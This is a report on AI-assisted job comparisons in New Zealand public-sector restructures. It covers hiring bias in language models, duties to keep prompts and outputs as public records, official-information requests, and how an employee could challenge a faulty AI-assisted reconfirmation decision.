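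More capable models will probably make fewer obvious mistakes, and they might well apply the same standard to five people more consistently than a tired panel does. But affected employees still need to find any errors in their own cases, and better average performance doesn't help them do that.

### Career gaps and other proxies

New Zealand's Human Rights Act prohibits employers from discriminating on grounds including sex, family status, age, disability and ethnic origin. It also covers indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one of these groups and the employer has no good reason for it.

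Deleting names from the files doesn't prevent that. A career gap can stand in for childbirth or illness, part-time hours for caring duties, and a graduation year for age. Suppose Carla got only five for experience because the panel counted years of continuous work and she had taken parental leave. If the panel had scored what her experience enables her to do, she might have got six. With the 45/35/20 weights, that lifts her total from 6.75 to 7.10, and she keeps her position ahead of Dev. The panel can fix this by asking why the score is five. A model trained to associate gaps with weaker candidates may lower her score without listing the gap as a reason.

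Several recent experiments measured bias by giving models applications that differed only in clues to the applicant's identity. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés. Women got higher scores than similar men, and Black men got lower ones. The differences would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

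*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps when prompts included realistic details such as a company's name and a strict hiring quota. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, and the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The two studies' results for Black men differ, which suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the prompt. An agency therefore can't correct for the bias with a standard adjustment, and a test that leaves out realistic details may miss it.

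Bias also depends on whether a model compares candidates or rates them separately. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, each from an equally qualified man and woman, and all 22 chose the woman more often. Most also tended to choose the candidate listed first. The gender difference almost vanished when the models rated each CV alone, but selection requires comparing people with one another.

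AI-written summaries can also be biased. In *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) changed only the signs of race and found meaningful differences in about 10% of the summaries models wrote. For gender, the figure was about 1%. This is a problem for New South Wales, which allows summaries on the grounds that they aren't decisions.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models prefer résumés they wrote, a bias that would be new to most HR departments. In simulated hiring, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. In a restructure, a coordinator who drafts an application with the office's AI assistant could beat an equally qualified colleague who writes without it, if the same model screens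 the applications.

Newer models have replaced the ones used in these experiments, and people discriminate too. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points, about the same as the effect An and colleagues measured. So a model may be no worse than the average recruiter. However, a model applies the same bias to everyone it scores, while three panel members with different prejudices may notice one another's. They are less likely to do so if all three have seen the model's ranking first, because people readily follow biased recommendations.

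### What the manager must be able to justify

Under the original weights, Dev loses his position to Carla by 0.1. He is entitled to ask why, and the manager should be able to answer without mentioning software:

- why the job needs these three criteria, and why skills count for half;
- when the agency fixed the weights, and who had seen the candidates' files by then;
- what evidence earned him a six for skills, and what a seven would have taken;
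- whether the panel checked that his personnel record was right;
- how it separated two people whom the scores couldn't.

"The system ranked you fourth" answers none of these questions. An adequate entry in the file would be: "Dev and Carla scored within 0.3 of each other, which the selection rules treat as a tie. Both did the same purchasing exercise, which two panel members marked without seeing their names. Carla noticed that the cheapest supplier's breathing sets did not meet the safety standard, and Dev did not. The new position approves purchases of up to $500,000, so this difference counted most." Dev may think the exercise was a poor test of seven years' good work, and he might be right, but he can see which reasons to dispute.

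## Keeping records and answering information requests

Dev can dispute the panel's reasons only if the agency still has a record of them when he asks. Language models add a new way to lose such records. An adviser can compare two jobs in a chat window, copy a line into the assessment and close the window without saving the rest. In New Zealand, one statute requires agencies to keep records and another lets people request them.

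### What the law counts as a record

The *Public Records Act 2005* applies to Crown entities such as Fire and Emergency New Zealand as well as to ministries. Section 17 requires them to create and maintain "full and accurate records", following normal, prudent business practice. The duty extends to work that an agency contracts out, including comparisons that a contractor runs. Section 18 forbids anyone to dispose of a public record without authority from the Chief Archivist, the official who leads government record-keeping, unless another Act requires the disposal. Ministers can relax other parts of the Act for some agencies, but not these two sections.

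The definition of a record covers any information that someone has compiled, recorded or stored, including on a computer, whether or not anyone filed it. A prompt asking an AI office assistant to compare two jobs and the assistant's answer both seem to qualify as soon as the software stores them.

If the software stored a comparison and someone later deleted it, the agency needs to show that the Chief Archivist had authorised the deletion. If the software never stored one, the agency may still have breached section 17, which requires it to create records as well as maintain them. A prudent employer deciding who would lose their job would probably have saved a copy.

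### Official advice on AI records

Archives New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and public and local authority records* (2023), which contains the Chief Archivist's guidance, states that outputs created using AI are public records. It also says agencies should document how they use AI and how it affects their other records. An accompanying checklist has them record what the system is, what they will use it for, and how.

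The government's AI toolkit is more specific about prompts. In one scenario in the New Zealand Government's *Public information and AI*, an adviser drafts a document with generative AI and then edits it. The agency may need to keep the final version, the AI draft if it "contributed meaningfully", the prompt if a reader would need it to understand how the tool produced the content, and evidence that staff reviewed the result. In another, an agency tries a tool and abandons it, but may still need to keep a sample of the outputs. The 30-pair pilot described earlier would belong in the agency's files even if the agency then dropped the tool.

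Under this advice, an agency that believes its tool contributed nothing meaningful has a reason to discard the output, even though the output is the best evidence for that belief.

### Can an agency discard the comparison?

Archives New Zealand issues general disposal authorities, which let all agencies destroy common types of record after a set time without the Chief Archivist approving each deletion. Two of them could apply to a restructure. *General disposal authority 6* (2013), or GDA6, covers corporate records such as personnel files. *General disposal authority 7* (2013), or GDA7, covers short-lived working material, which staff can destroy once they no longer need it, without logging each deletion.

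| Record | Authority | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Position specifications and the evaluation or sizing of individual jobs | GDA6 | 7 years |
| Individual grievances, disputes and dismissals | GDA6 | 7 years |
| Change proposals that alter strategic corporate policy | GDA6 | 10 years, then transfer to the national archives |
| Selection interviews, notes and tests | GDA6 | Until the agency has no further need of them |
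| Working notes used to prepare a final document | GDA7 | Until the agency has no further need of them |

Under the fourth row, an agency could destroy the panel's marks for Carla and Dev years before it could destroy the specification of the job they competed for. It would be sensible to keep the marks at least until nobody can challenge the result.

Neither authority mentions prompts. The class for working notes fits an AI comparison much better than GDA7's class for files that an operating system generates by itself, such as thumbnail images. The comparison doesn't belong in that class because a person asked for it.

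There is a reasonable argument for treating comparisons as working notes. An assessor who highlights passages in two printed job descriptions doesn't file the marked pages, and few people would call that unlawful. GDA7 expressly includes rough calculations and superseded outlines. On this view, the position impact assessment is the complete record, and the AI output was only a step towards it.

The first argument against is that GDA7 covers only records that nobody needs as evidence or for legal purposes. An agency about to make people redundant should expect some of them to object. GDA7 also excludes drafts that provide evidence of reasons, and informal records when no full official record exists. If the assessment reads only "very similar", and the list of differences appeared only in the chat window, the output was the real record of the comparison.

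The two authorities also refer readers to each other. According to Archives New Zealand's *General disposal authorities*, GDA7 doesn't cover common corporate functions, for which agencies should use GDA6. GDA6 leaves out most short-lived records and refers readers to GDA7. But under GDA6, agencies should take the more conservative option if there is any concern about which class applies. That would mean treating a comparison of positions like a job evaluation and keeping it for seven years.

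GDA7 lets staff destroy working notes only when nobody needs or actively uses them. Fire and Emergency had made no final decisions when it answered Quicken, and its staff could still have disputed whether their jobs matched, so someone may still have needed the output. The agency could reply that its assessors had no more use for it once they had finished their assessments.

The output was probably a working note if the assessor read both documents and recorded every difference that mattered, but not if they relied on the tool's list. Nobody can tell which happened once the output is gone, so an agency should keep every comparison it makes in a restructure.

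An agency planning a restructure now also needs to check that the disposal authorities are still in force. The published GDA6 was due to expire in May 2026 and GDA7 in August 2026, although Archives New Zealand's *Disposal process* still directed agencies to both in August 2026. Fire and Emergency had told staff about its AI use well before either expiry date. If an authority has lapsed without a replacement, section 18 forbids the deletions that the authority used to permit.

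### Rules and reasons under the Official Information Act

*The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026), a letter from the Office of the Ombudsman, sets out how the Official Information Act applies when an agency uses AI to make or assist a decision. Gareth Derby, a principal adviser, sent it in February 2026 to Johniel Bocacao, one of the Victoria University researchers who had studied the government's AI guidance. The correspondence in Bocacao's *AI systems and OIA section 22 and 23* shows that the office was answering a general query, not ruling on a complaint. The letter isn't binding, but it came from the office that reviews agencies' refusals of information requests.

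Section 22 gives people access to documents containing the rules an agency uses for decisions that affect them personally. Derby quoted the Act's drafting committee, which in 1981 called such material "internal law" and expected to find it in manuals, circulars and desk files. He advised that agencies may now need a clear record of the instructions they have given an AI system, and may have to produce it on demand for anyone affected by a resulting decision.

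Whether a prompt contains a rule depends on its wording. "Treat the job as very similar if no more than 5% of the duties change" is a rule for deciding, and an employee should be able to get it. "List every difference between these documents" looks more like a clerical instruction. However, a prompt that asks about duties and skills but not pay would determine which changes the assessor is told about, so an employee has a reasonable argument for seeing it too. Fire and Emergency's written protocol on reconfirmation is clearly within section 22, whether or not its prompts are.

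Section 23 gives a person the right to reasons for a decision or recommendation about them, if they ask within a reasonable time. The agency must then write a statement containing:

- its findings on the important facts;
- a reference to the information behind those findings, with some exceptions;
- its actual reasons at the time, rather than reasons it thought of later.

If AI assisted with the decision, the statement should at least identify the AI, describe what it did and any parameters it had, and explain its part in the process. Derby advised agencies that use AI to pick out important facts from a large volume of material to keep a record of those facts and the material the AI used. This advice covers using AI to list the differences between hundreds of pairs of position descriptions.

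Section 23 obliges an agency to write a statement when asked, even if no document exists. If the agency had saved no records and Ana asked why it had not reconfirmed her, somebody would have to write the statement from memory. Bocacao considers sections 22 and 23 the most significant constraint on government use of AI.

### Employees and confidential opinions

Derby's letter doesn't mention employees, but the conditions he listed don't exclude them. The decision has to concern the requester in particular and directly affect their rights or interests. A decision about whether Ana's new job matches her old one concerns her in particular, although a decision to close a whole branch may concern a class of people. Because section 23 also covers recommendations, Ana might be able to make a request as soon as an assessor recommends against reconfirming her, before any manager decides.

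The Act makes an exception for evaluative material, meaning opinions compiled solely to judge a person's suitability for getting, keeping or leaving a job, or for promotion. An agency can omit its reference to such material if disclosing it would break a promise of confidence to whoever supplied it. The exception might protect a referee who commented frankly on Dev's purchasing work, but the agency would still owe Dev the reasons for its decision.

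An AI-assisted comparison doesn't seem to qualify for withholding, since it describes two jobs rather than a person's suitability and wasn't produced under a promise of confidentiality. An AI summary of referees' comments is harder to classify, because it could reveal what a referee said in confidence. The agency could withhold that part and release the rest.

### "Does not exist" and "not held"

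Quicken couldn't have used section 23, since the restructure didn't affect her own job. She made an ordinary request for documents, which an agency can refuse under section 18(e) if the documents don't exist or it can't find them after reasonable efforts. Under section 18(g), an agency can refuse a request for information, rather than documents, if it doesn't hold the information and has no grounds to think that another public body does.

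Fire and Emergency New Zealand relied on section 18(e), but its explanation mixed the two ideas. It wrote that it did not "hold or retain" the outputs or hold records of the prompts, that "this information is not saved", and that the document therefore did not exist. Those phrases could describe several sequences of events, which have different consequences.

| What may have happened | Is section 18(e) a sound reason? | What remains to explain |
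|---|---|---|
| The tool never stored the text | Yes | Why nobody made a record, under section 17 of the Public Records Act |
| The tool stored the text and someone deleted it | Yes | What authorised the deletion, under section 18 of that Act |
| A contractor still has the text | No, because the law treats a contractor's information as the agency's own | Why the agency didn't ask the contractor |
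| The text is in a system log | Not until the agency has made a reasonable search | Who searched, and where |
| An assessor remembers the prompt | Yes for the document, but the agency could still describe the prompt | Why it didn't |

The situation in the third row is a real possibility because external contractors worked on the proposal. In its letter, the agency doesn't mention asking them or describe any search.

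A poor search can make it seem that a document doesn't exist. In July 2026 John Allen, the Chief Ombudsman, found that the Prime Minister should have released a climate briefing note to an environmental group. According to the Office of the Ombudsman's *The Chief Ombudsman has released the findings of his investigation* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office failed to identify the note when it consulted people about the request, and so effectively withheld it. Allen also referred the matter to the Chief Archivist. If a request concerns a comparison made using AI, a reasonable search would include the assessors, any contractors and whoever administers the software.

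Before refusing under section 18(e), an agency must also consider whether talking to the requester would help them ask for something it does have. The published correspondence shows no such conversation between the agency's acknowledgement of Quicken's request and its refusal. In the refusal, the agency did at least tell her that position impact assessments existed.

Agencies have an incentive to keep fewer records. The NZ Herald reported that Peter Boshier, Allen's predecessor, warned about agencies that kept poor records to avoid releasing them. Nothing suggests that Fire and Emergency had this motive, and its staff may never have thought of a chat as a record. But its own *Disposal Schedules Guide* tells them that the agency can't dispose of any records or information without the Chief Archivist's authority.

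### Could a log have held the text?

Many AI products keep more than their users realise. Microsoft's Copilot for organisations normally stores prompts and answers where an administrator can search for them, unless the organisation has set them to expire. Fire and Emergency hasn't named its tool, so "not saved" could mean that nobody copied the text into the filing system, that the product never stored it, or that an automatic setting deleted it.

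The Public Service Commission (2026) has shown how much an agency can find out about its own use of Copilot. In response to an official information request, it reported that 209 users had submitted 19,224 prompts between October and December 2025, or about 92 each. It also gave an average of 470 a day, which implies about 41 days of use in a quarter with about 60 working days. But a system can count prompts without keeping their wording. Nobody had asked the Commission for the wording, so its figures don't show whether it had any, let alone whether Fire and Emergency did.

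Automatic deletion can destroy a record after someone has requested it but before the agency replies. The Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* explains that QChat, the state government's own assistant, keeps conversations for three months and disposes of them once six months have passed. If Fire and Emergency had used the same setting and an adviser had run a comparison on 5 November 2025, the system would have deleted it around 5 May 2026, two months after Quicken asked for it and three weeks before the agency replied. There is no evidence that this happened, but an agency should suspend automatic deletion as soon as a request arrives, even if it is still disputing the requester's eligibility.

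Another New Zealand agency, the Ministry for Regulation, has kept some of its prompts. In July 2025 it released the prompts it had used to analyse public submissions on the proposed Regulatory Standards Bill (Ministry for Regulation, 2025). In June 2026 it released another, from a project that mapped regulatory systems (Ministry for Regulation, 2026). That prompt required results in a fixed data format, which suggests that a program sent it. Prompts inside programs are easier to keep because saving the program also saves the prompt. Fire and Emergency had hundreds of similar comparisons to run, so it could have used one prompt for all of them and saved it once.

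### What the position impact assessment can show

Without the prompts and outputs, the position impact assessment has to contain the full explanation. A good one records the differences the assessor found, how much each mattered, and who reached the conclusion and when. If the equipment coordinator's assessment describes the tenfold rise in the spending limit as minor, anyone who reads it can see the mistake and challenge it.

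The agency can't tell from the assessment whether the assessor copied the tool's list or wrote it independently. So if the assessment omits the spending limit, the agency can't tell whether the tool, the prompt or the assessor was at fault, or how many other files to recheck. It may need to recheck every comparison if the prompt was faulty, but only that person's assessments if the assessor was careless.

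### Archives advice in Australia

Australian federal agencies have clearer advice than New Zealand's. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* allows staff to destroy many AI outputs after use, as they would rough drafts. But agencies must keep outputs that support high-risk or sensitive matters, or that they rely on for decisions. A comparison that helps determine whether someone keeps their job seems to meet both descriptions.

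The National Archives is less strict about prompts. It doesn't expect agencies to keep most of them, except those that people would need to understand how an important output came about. If an agency can't keep a prompt that it needs as evidence, it may have to consider whether AI is appropriate for the task. This part of the Australian advice is especially useful for anyone planning a restructure, because they can consider the question before making any comparisons instead of waiting until someone complains.

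Queensland has broader requirements. Its agencies must document all their interactions with generative AI, including prompts, responses and processing steps, and keep these records for as long as their value requires. QChat is only for short-lived material, so staff have to copy anything more important into a proper filing system. Under the Queensland Government's *Transitory and short-term public records*, staff also check whether a short-lived record is relevant to an information request or to accountability before they discard it. GDA7's schedule doesn't include a check for information requests.

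Staff ask AI assistants thousands of trivial questions, and they may ignore a rule that requires them to keep every prompt, whether it is "shorten this email" or a redundancy comparison. The federal approach of deciding what to keep based on risk seems better in general, but both approaches require keeping prompts used to compare positions.

### A British minister's chats

In March 2025 New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT conversations held by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. His questions included which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The release showed that a government could treat a chat with a language model as information it held and could disclose.

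Requests for ministers' ChatGPT exchanges do not always succeed. On 14 March, someone asked for those of four ministers in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its response, *ChatGPT history for ministers in DSIT* (2025), the department confirmed that it held the information but withheld it.

That requester was still in a better position than Quicken. If a department refuses to release a document it holds, someone independent can read it and decide whether the refusal was right. If an agency hasn't kept its prompt, a successful complaint may lead to criticism or better practice next time, but it can't recover the prompt.

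### The Ombudsman's October 2026 guidance

The New Zealand Ombudsman's office published three guides on AI and official information in October 2026, for requesters, complainants and agencies. The guides mainly respond to people using AI to write requests, which the Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) reports has increased significantly. Central government agencies, not counting the police and defence force, completed over 87,000 requests in the last financial year. The office advises requesters to be clear and concise, and to remember that AI can invent laws and cases. In Britain, the ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* covers when to ask for clarification of a request that AI has made too complicated.

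The guide for agencies offers tips on handling information requests. Allen also suggested that agencies could use AI themselves to find relevant information and propose redactions, as long as people remain accountable for the decision. The announcement doesn't mention whether agencies should keep the prompts and outputs from their own work, or release them. Derby's February letter is much more useful on that subject.

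### A minimum record for one comparison

An agency can meet most of these demands with six items. For the equipment coordinator, the file would look like this:

| Item | What the agency saves |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Product, model version, settings and date |
| Prompt | The exact text, including any standing instructions |
| Both documents | The versions the tool received, even if someone later corrected them |
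| Output | The complete answer from every run, unedited |
| Reviewer's corrections | "The tool listed the monthly report as a new duty. Only the wording has changed." Name and date |
| Decision and reasons | "Not suitable for reconfirmation. The spending limit is ten times higher and the grade rises by two." The manager's name, delegation and date |

Of these records, an agency is most likely to skip the corrections, but they would have helped Fire and Emergency most. If assessors had regularly struck out wrong entries and added missing ones, their notes would have supported the agency's statement that AI didn't influence the decisions. A reviewer who agrees with everything should write "no corrections", so that nobody mistakes a blank space for a completed review.

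Some managers will worry that keeping records of mistakes will embarrass the agency. In the hypothetical agency with 700 roles, the file would contain 60 wrong flags, which a journalist could use in a critical story, but it would also show that an assessor corrected most of them.

Storage costs almost nothing. If each position description takes 200 kilobytes and the agency keeps six outputs of 20 kilobytes for every role, the total is

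700 × ((2 × 200) + (6 × 20)) = 364,000 kilobytes,

or about 0.4 gigabytes, which fits on the cheapest memory stick.

Staff time is the main expense. If it takes two minutes per role to save the output and link the documents, three to note corrections, and five to write the decision and reasons, 700 roles would take about 117 hours and cost $7,000 at $60 an hour. The agency ought to write reasons whether or not it uses AI, so using the tool adds only half of this, or 58 hours and $3,500. Recording the product and the prompt adds perhaps another day, since this is done once for the whole restructure. These times are guesses, and a disputed role would take longer. But the extra record-keeping could take twice as long and still cost less than a fifth of Ana's redundancy payment.

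## Challenging a decision that AI assisted

An employee who thinks a comparison was wrong can complain in several places, most of which have deadlines. Suppose Ana is one of three training coordinators, and her agency replaces their positions with three "learning lead" positions in the same offices and on the same pay. Ana's current position description lists "supervises four trainers" among her duties. The new description keeps that duty but puts it under the reporting line, as "Direct reports: four trainers". The AI tool wrongly lists the supervision as removed. The assessor copies this into the position impact assessment as a significant loss of responsibility, and the manager accepts it.

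On 1 February 2027 the agency tells Ana and her two colleagues that it won't reconfirm them, and opens the three jobs to all affected staff. Ana applies but doesn't get one. Her employment ends on 30 April, and she receives $37,400 in redundancy compensation.

### Going back to the agency

Ana should first ask the agency to reconsider, because until it fills the jobs, it can fix the mistake by reading one line of the new job description. No general statute appears to give employees a right to an internal review of a reconfirmation decision, so the procedure depends on the agency's protocol or the employment agreement. An internal review doesn't pause the time limit for raising a personal grievance, the formal claim an employee brings against an employer, but Ana can request the review and raise the grievance in one email. Community Law's *Raising a personal grievance* notes that an employee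 can raise a grievance verbally, but recommends doing it in writing so that there is a record of the details.

She can request information the same day. The Official Information Act entitles her to reasons for the decision. Under the Privacy Act she can ask for the assessment filed under her name and, arguably, the AI output behind it. The agency has 20 working days to respond, so if she asks on 2 February, she should have an answer in early March, while she still works there. She can also ask the agency to correct the entry about supervision or, if it refuses, to attach her own statement.

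| Route | Ana's deadline | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Set by the agency's protocol | A corrected assessment, perhaps the job |
| Reasons under the Official Information Act | A reasonable time after the decision | A written statement of facts and reasons |
| Request for personal information | None | Copies and corrections |
| Grievance over the refusal to reconfirm | 1 May 2027 | Lost wages, compensation, a suitable position |
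| Written reasons for the dismissal | 29 June 2027 | A statement within 14 days |
| Grievance over the dismissal | 28 July 2027 | Reinstatement, lost wages, compensation |
| Complaint to the Privacy Commissioner, Human Rights Commission or Ombudsman | About a year, since each can decline older complaints | Investigation, settlement or recommendations |

The two grievances have different deadlines because the 90 days run from the action in dispute, or from when the employee learns of it, if later. If Ana waits to see whether she gets one of the new jobs, she may have one day left to dispute the refusal itself.

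The rule for people who learn of an action later helps those whom the agency wrongly reconfirmed. The equipment coordinator might not discover the new $500,000 spending limit until months after accepting the job, and could argue that the 90 days began on the day of discovery. The agency would reply that the limit was in the description it sent the coordinator.

### From grievance to court

Ana can raise a grievance under New Zealand's Employment Relations Act, claiming that the agency dismissed her unjustifiably or that some other unjustifiable action disadvantaged her at work. A grievance is the only way to challenge the dismissal itself in court.

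A disadvantage claim doesn't cover an action that arises solely from the interpretation or operation of an employment agreement. If the reconfirmation test is in a collective agreement, as it is for the Ministry of Education's field staff, an employee who still has a job may instead need to bring a "dispute" about what the clause means. This limit doesn't apply to dismissals, so Ana can challenge hers even if the test is in a collective agreement.

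Mediation usually comes next. *Part Eight*, from the secondary teachers' union PPTA, describes the government's mediation service as free and independent. If mediation fails, Ana can apply to the Employment Relations Authority within three years of raising the grievance. The Authority does its own investigation and can call for evidence, including a log from the AI tool.

Either side can take the Authority's decision to the Employment Court, which can rehear the whole case. Law Insider's *Personal Grievances*, a collection of contract clauses, lists a 28-day limit for doing this and a further 28-day limit for an appeal to the Court of Appeal on a point of law.

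The process can be slow. HRD's *Employer pays $18,000 for rushing a genuine redundancy process* reports on John Pio, a sales manager who received notice of redundancy in April 2023 and a determination in March 2026. An agency may restructure again in that time. Ana can ask the Authority to put her back in a job until it hears the case, but she must sign a promise to cover any damages it later decides she should pay, and few people who have just lost their income will be comfortable doing that.

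### What a fair and reasonable employer could have done

Section 103A sets the test for both grievances. The Authority asks whether a fair and reasonable employer, facing the same circumstances, could have made the same decision in the same way. Taking account of the employer's resources, it must consider whether the employer investigated sufficiently, raised its concerns, gave the employee a reasonable chance to respond, and genuinely considered the response. Parliament wrote these factors with misconduct in mind, but the Authority can weigh any other factor it thinks appropriate.

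The word "could" gives employers some discretion. NBR's *The case of the airline pilot and the young female flight attendant* describes a Court of Appeal ruling that there is a range of fair and reasonable responses to any situation. Two sensible managers can disagree about whether a bigger budget makes a job significantly different, and the Authority shouldn't overrule one just because it prefers the other's view.

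That latitude doesn't extend easily to a factual mistake. The law firm Anderson Lloyd (2026) discusses *Grace Team Accounting v Brake*, in which a practice made a senior accountant redundant because it believed it couldn't afford to keep her. Its financial analysis was wrong, and the practice was significantly more profitable than the redundancy proposal had shown. The court found the dismissal unjustified because the employer had relied on wrong information when correct information was readily available.

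Ana's case is similar. It takes judgement to decide whether losing four direct reports would make her job significantly different, but whether she lost them is a question of fact. The correct answer was in a document the agency itself had written, and an assessor could have found it in perhaps half an hour.

The comparison with *Grace Team* has limits. The New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Grace Team Accounting Ltd v Brake* records that the case arose under an earlier version of section 103A, which asked what a fair and reasonable employer *would* have done. The agency could also argue that a sensible employer with 700 comparisons and a deadline could rely on a tool it had tested. That argument has some force if the agency tested the tool properly, told assessors about the error rate and had them read both documents, since even a careful process will produce occasional mistakes. The argument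 has little force if nobody read the new description, because an agency that knows its tool misses things and has no one looking for them has accepted that some employees will get the wrong result.

Using AI isn't itself a breach of section 103A. If the assessor had missed the reporting line without any software, Ana would have much the same claim. The tool matters because it may explain why nobody checked the reporting line.

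### The 2026 changes

New Zealand's *Employment Relations Amendment Act 2026* took effect on 21 February 2026. The New Zealand Government (2025) said the bill would "re-tilt the personal grievance system" to better balance the interests of employers and employees. Three of the Act's changes could affect a redundancy.

The most important change is that the Authority can no longer find a dismissal unjustifiable solely because of defects in the employer's process if those defects didn't result in unfair treatment. Previously, this protection applied only if the defects were also minor. Now an agency can admit to a serious failing, such as never reading the documents, and still defend the dismissal by arguing that it treated the employee fairly.

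Suppose the learning-lead job had also moved up two pay grades. Ana wouldn't have qualified for reconfirmation even if the assessor had noticed the four trainers, and the agency would say that its mistake made no difference. Ana could answer that losing the chance to comment on the comparison was unfair in itself. The amendment doesn't define unfair treatment, so the courts will have to decide how far unfairness depends on the outcome. If they decide that it depends almost entirely on the outcome, an agency could let a tool do all the reading and lose only those challenges where the tool's mistake led to the wrong decision.

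The second change removes rights from highly paid staff. Employment New Zealand's *Employment Relations Act changes take effect today* explains that employees who earn $200,000 or more can no longer bring a grievance over their dismissal unless they and their employer agree otherwise in writing. They also lose the right to see relevant information before the employer decides to dismiss them, and the right to written reasons under the Employment Relations Act. People who were already in their jobs, or who moved to another position through a restructure, keep these protections for 12 months. Cuts already planned for early 2027 will fall both before and after that period ends. A public-sector manager on $210,000 who loses their job in January 2027 can bring a grievance, but a colleague dismissed in March probably can't.

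Parliament didn't remove the separate right to reasons under the Official Information Act. A highly paid public servant can therefore still demand an explanation that a manager in a private company can't, but will have fewer ways to use it.

The third change bars reinstatement and compensation for hurt feelings if the employee's own action contributed to the grievance. This will seldom matter in a redundancy. An agency might invoke it against someone who ignored repeated requests to correct their position description, but saying nothing probably doesn't count as an "action".

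### What each side has to show

Ana has to show that the agency dismissed her, which nobody disputes, and the agency then has to justify the dismissal. In practice she needs three documents: her old position description, the new one and the assessment. She can point to the four trainers in both descriptions and to the line in the assessment that lists them as gone. She should also show that the pay, location and other duties match, because then an accurate comparison would have led to reconfirmation.

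It helps Ana that there were three coordinators and three new jobs, because the agency could have reconfirmed everyone. If it had created only two jobs, she would have had to compete anyway, and the Authority might award her only part of what she lost.

The agency should produce the assessor's notes, the manager's reasons, the prompt and the output. Its best defence would be a note in which the assessor explained, for example, that the four trainers were moving to another team and the new description was out of date. This would show that an apparent mistake was a considered judgement, which the Authority would be slower to interfere with.

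If the agency kept the output, Ana can compare it with the assessment. If both contain the sentence "Supervisory responsibility has been removed", the assessor very probably copied it from the output. Her colleagues can use the same evidence, as can anyone else whose new description puts supervision under the reporting line.

If the agency didn't keep the tool's output, Ana can probably still win, because the two position descriptions prove the mistake. She can't show why it happened, but the missing output hurts the agency's case more, because the agency can no longer show that the assessor considered the tool's answer and had reasons for accepting it.

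A missing output harms the employee more when the dispute is about judgement. If the assessment says only that the jobs are "not sufficiently aligned", Ana has no error to point to. A British tribunal faced a similar problem with a teacher, Mr Thompson, who knew his own redundancy score and his colleagues' anonymised scores but not how the school had reached them. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Is redundancy unfair if a teacher has no real opportunity to challenge*, the tribunal said this prevented it from properly assessing whether the scoring was fair, and it counted this against the school. The case didn't involve AI and isn't binding in New Zealand, but the Authority could reasonably take the same approach.

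New Zealand law has a stronger rule for wage and time records. If an employer fails to keep them, and this prejudices an employee's claim for unpaid wages, the Authority can accept what the employee says about pay and hours unless the employer proves it wrong. No equivalent rule covers a missing AI comparison. The Authority can draw its own conclusions from the comparison's absence, but it doesn't have to assume that the output would have helped Ana.

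### What Ana could win

If Ana asks for her job back and wins, the Authority must order the agency to reinstate her wherever practicable and reasonable. Her old position no longer exists, but the Authority can order the agency to give her one that is no less advantageous, which could be a learning-lead job. Somebody else will be doing that job by then, so the agency will probably argue that reinstatement isn't practicable.

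The Employment Court reinstated a redundant employee in *New Zealand Steel v Haddad*, a dispute over whether he had to interview for one of three similar IT roles. Employment New Zealand reports that the company had to pay all his lost wages and $25,000 in compensation. He had to repay his redundancy money because the court had reversed the redundancy.

On the same terms, if Ana was out of work for 30 weeks at $1,700 a week, she would receive

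(30 × $1,700) + $25,000 − $37,400 = $38,600,

as well as a job. The guaranteed part is smaller. For lost wages the Authority must award only her actual loss or three months' pay, whichever is less, which is about $22,100 for Ana. Anything above that is at its discretion. Pio received $18,000 and five months' wages even though his redundancy was genuine, because the employer hadn't consulted him properly.

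### Privacy and discrimination complaints

The Privacy Act requires an agency to take reasonable steps to make sure personal information is accurate, complete and not misleading before using it. This duty gives Ana a good basis for challenging an unchecked comparison once the agency attaches it to her name. The Privacy Commissioner can investigate, try to settle the complaint, and direct an agency to release information it has wrongly withheld. The Commissioner can't award damages, but the Human Rights Review Tribunal can, up to $350,000. An early request for her file would be more useful to Ana than a privacy case that ends long after her grievance.

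Discrimination would be a different claim. Suppose the agency reconfirmed everyone in a similar position except two people on parental leave, who hadn't been there to correct their descriptions. They could bring a grievance or start proceedings under the Human Rights Act, but not both. The choice becomes final only when they apply to the Authority or someone starts proceedings under the Act. They can therefore ask the Human Rights Commission for help first, but the 90 days keep running in the meantime.

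A good reason to choose the grievance is that the law presumes discrimination on the ground the employee alleges if they show that the employer treated them worse in one of the ways the Employment Relations Act lists. The employer then has to rebut this presumption, which may be hard for an agency that can't explain its tool's output.

### When the Ombudsman can step in

The Ombudsman can investigate how public agencies make decisions, but employees usually have to use employment law first. The Ombudsmen Act generally rules out an investigation if the person has a right to have a court or tribunal review the merits of the decision, unless special circumstances make it unreasonable to expect them to use that right. The Ombudsman can also decline a complaint when another adequate remedy exists. Ana can bring a grievance, so the Ombudsman would probably send her to the Authority. A manager on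 $210,000 who can no longer bring a grievance has a better argument for an investigation.

If the agency refuses to give Ana its reasons, or claims that a document doesn't exist, she can complain separately to the Ombudsman while her grievance continues. The Ombudsman can also investigate without a complaint, which would suit a case where a faulty method affected hundreds of people, each with too little at stake to sue.

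The February 2026 letter from the Office of the Ombudsman explains what an investigator would look for in an AI-assisted decision. Applied to Ana's case, the main grounds for criticism are:

- Irrelevant factors. The agency's rules disregard a change of title, so an assessor who counted "learning lead" against her because the tool listed it would have considered something irrelevant.
- Unverified facts. The agency should be able to show that it checked the relevant facts where appropriate and weighed them. Nobody checked whether the four trainers had gone.
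- Fettered discretion. This means that something prevented the manager from really choosing, such as an instruction to refuse reconfirmation whenever the tool reported a significant change.
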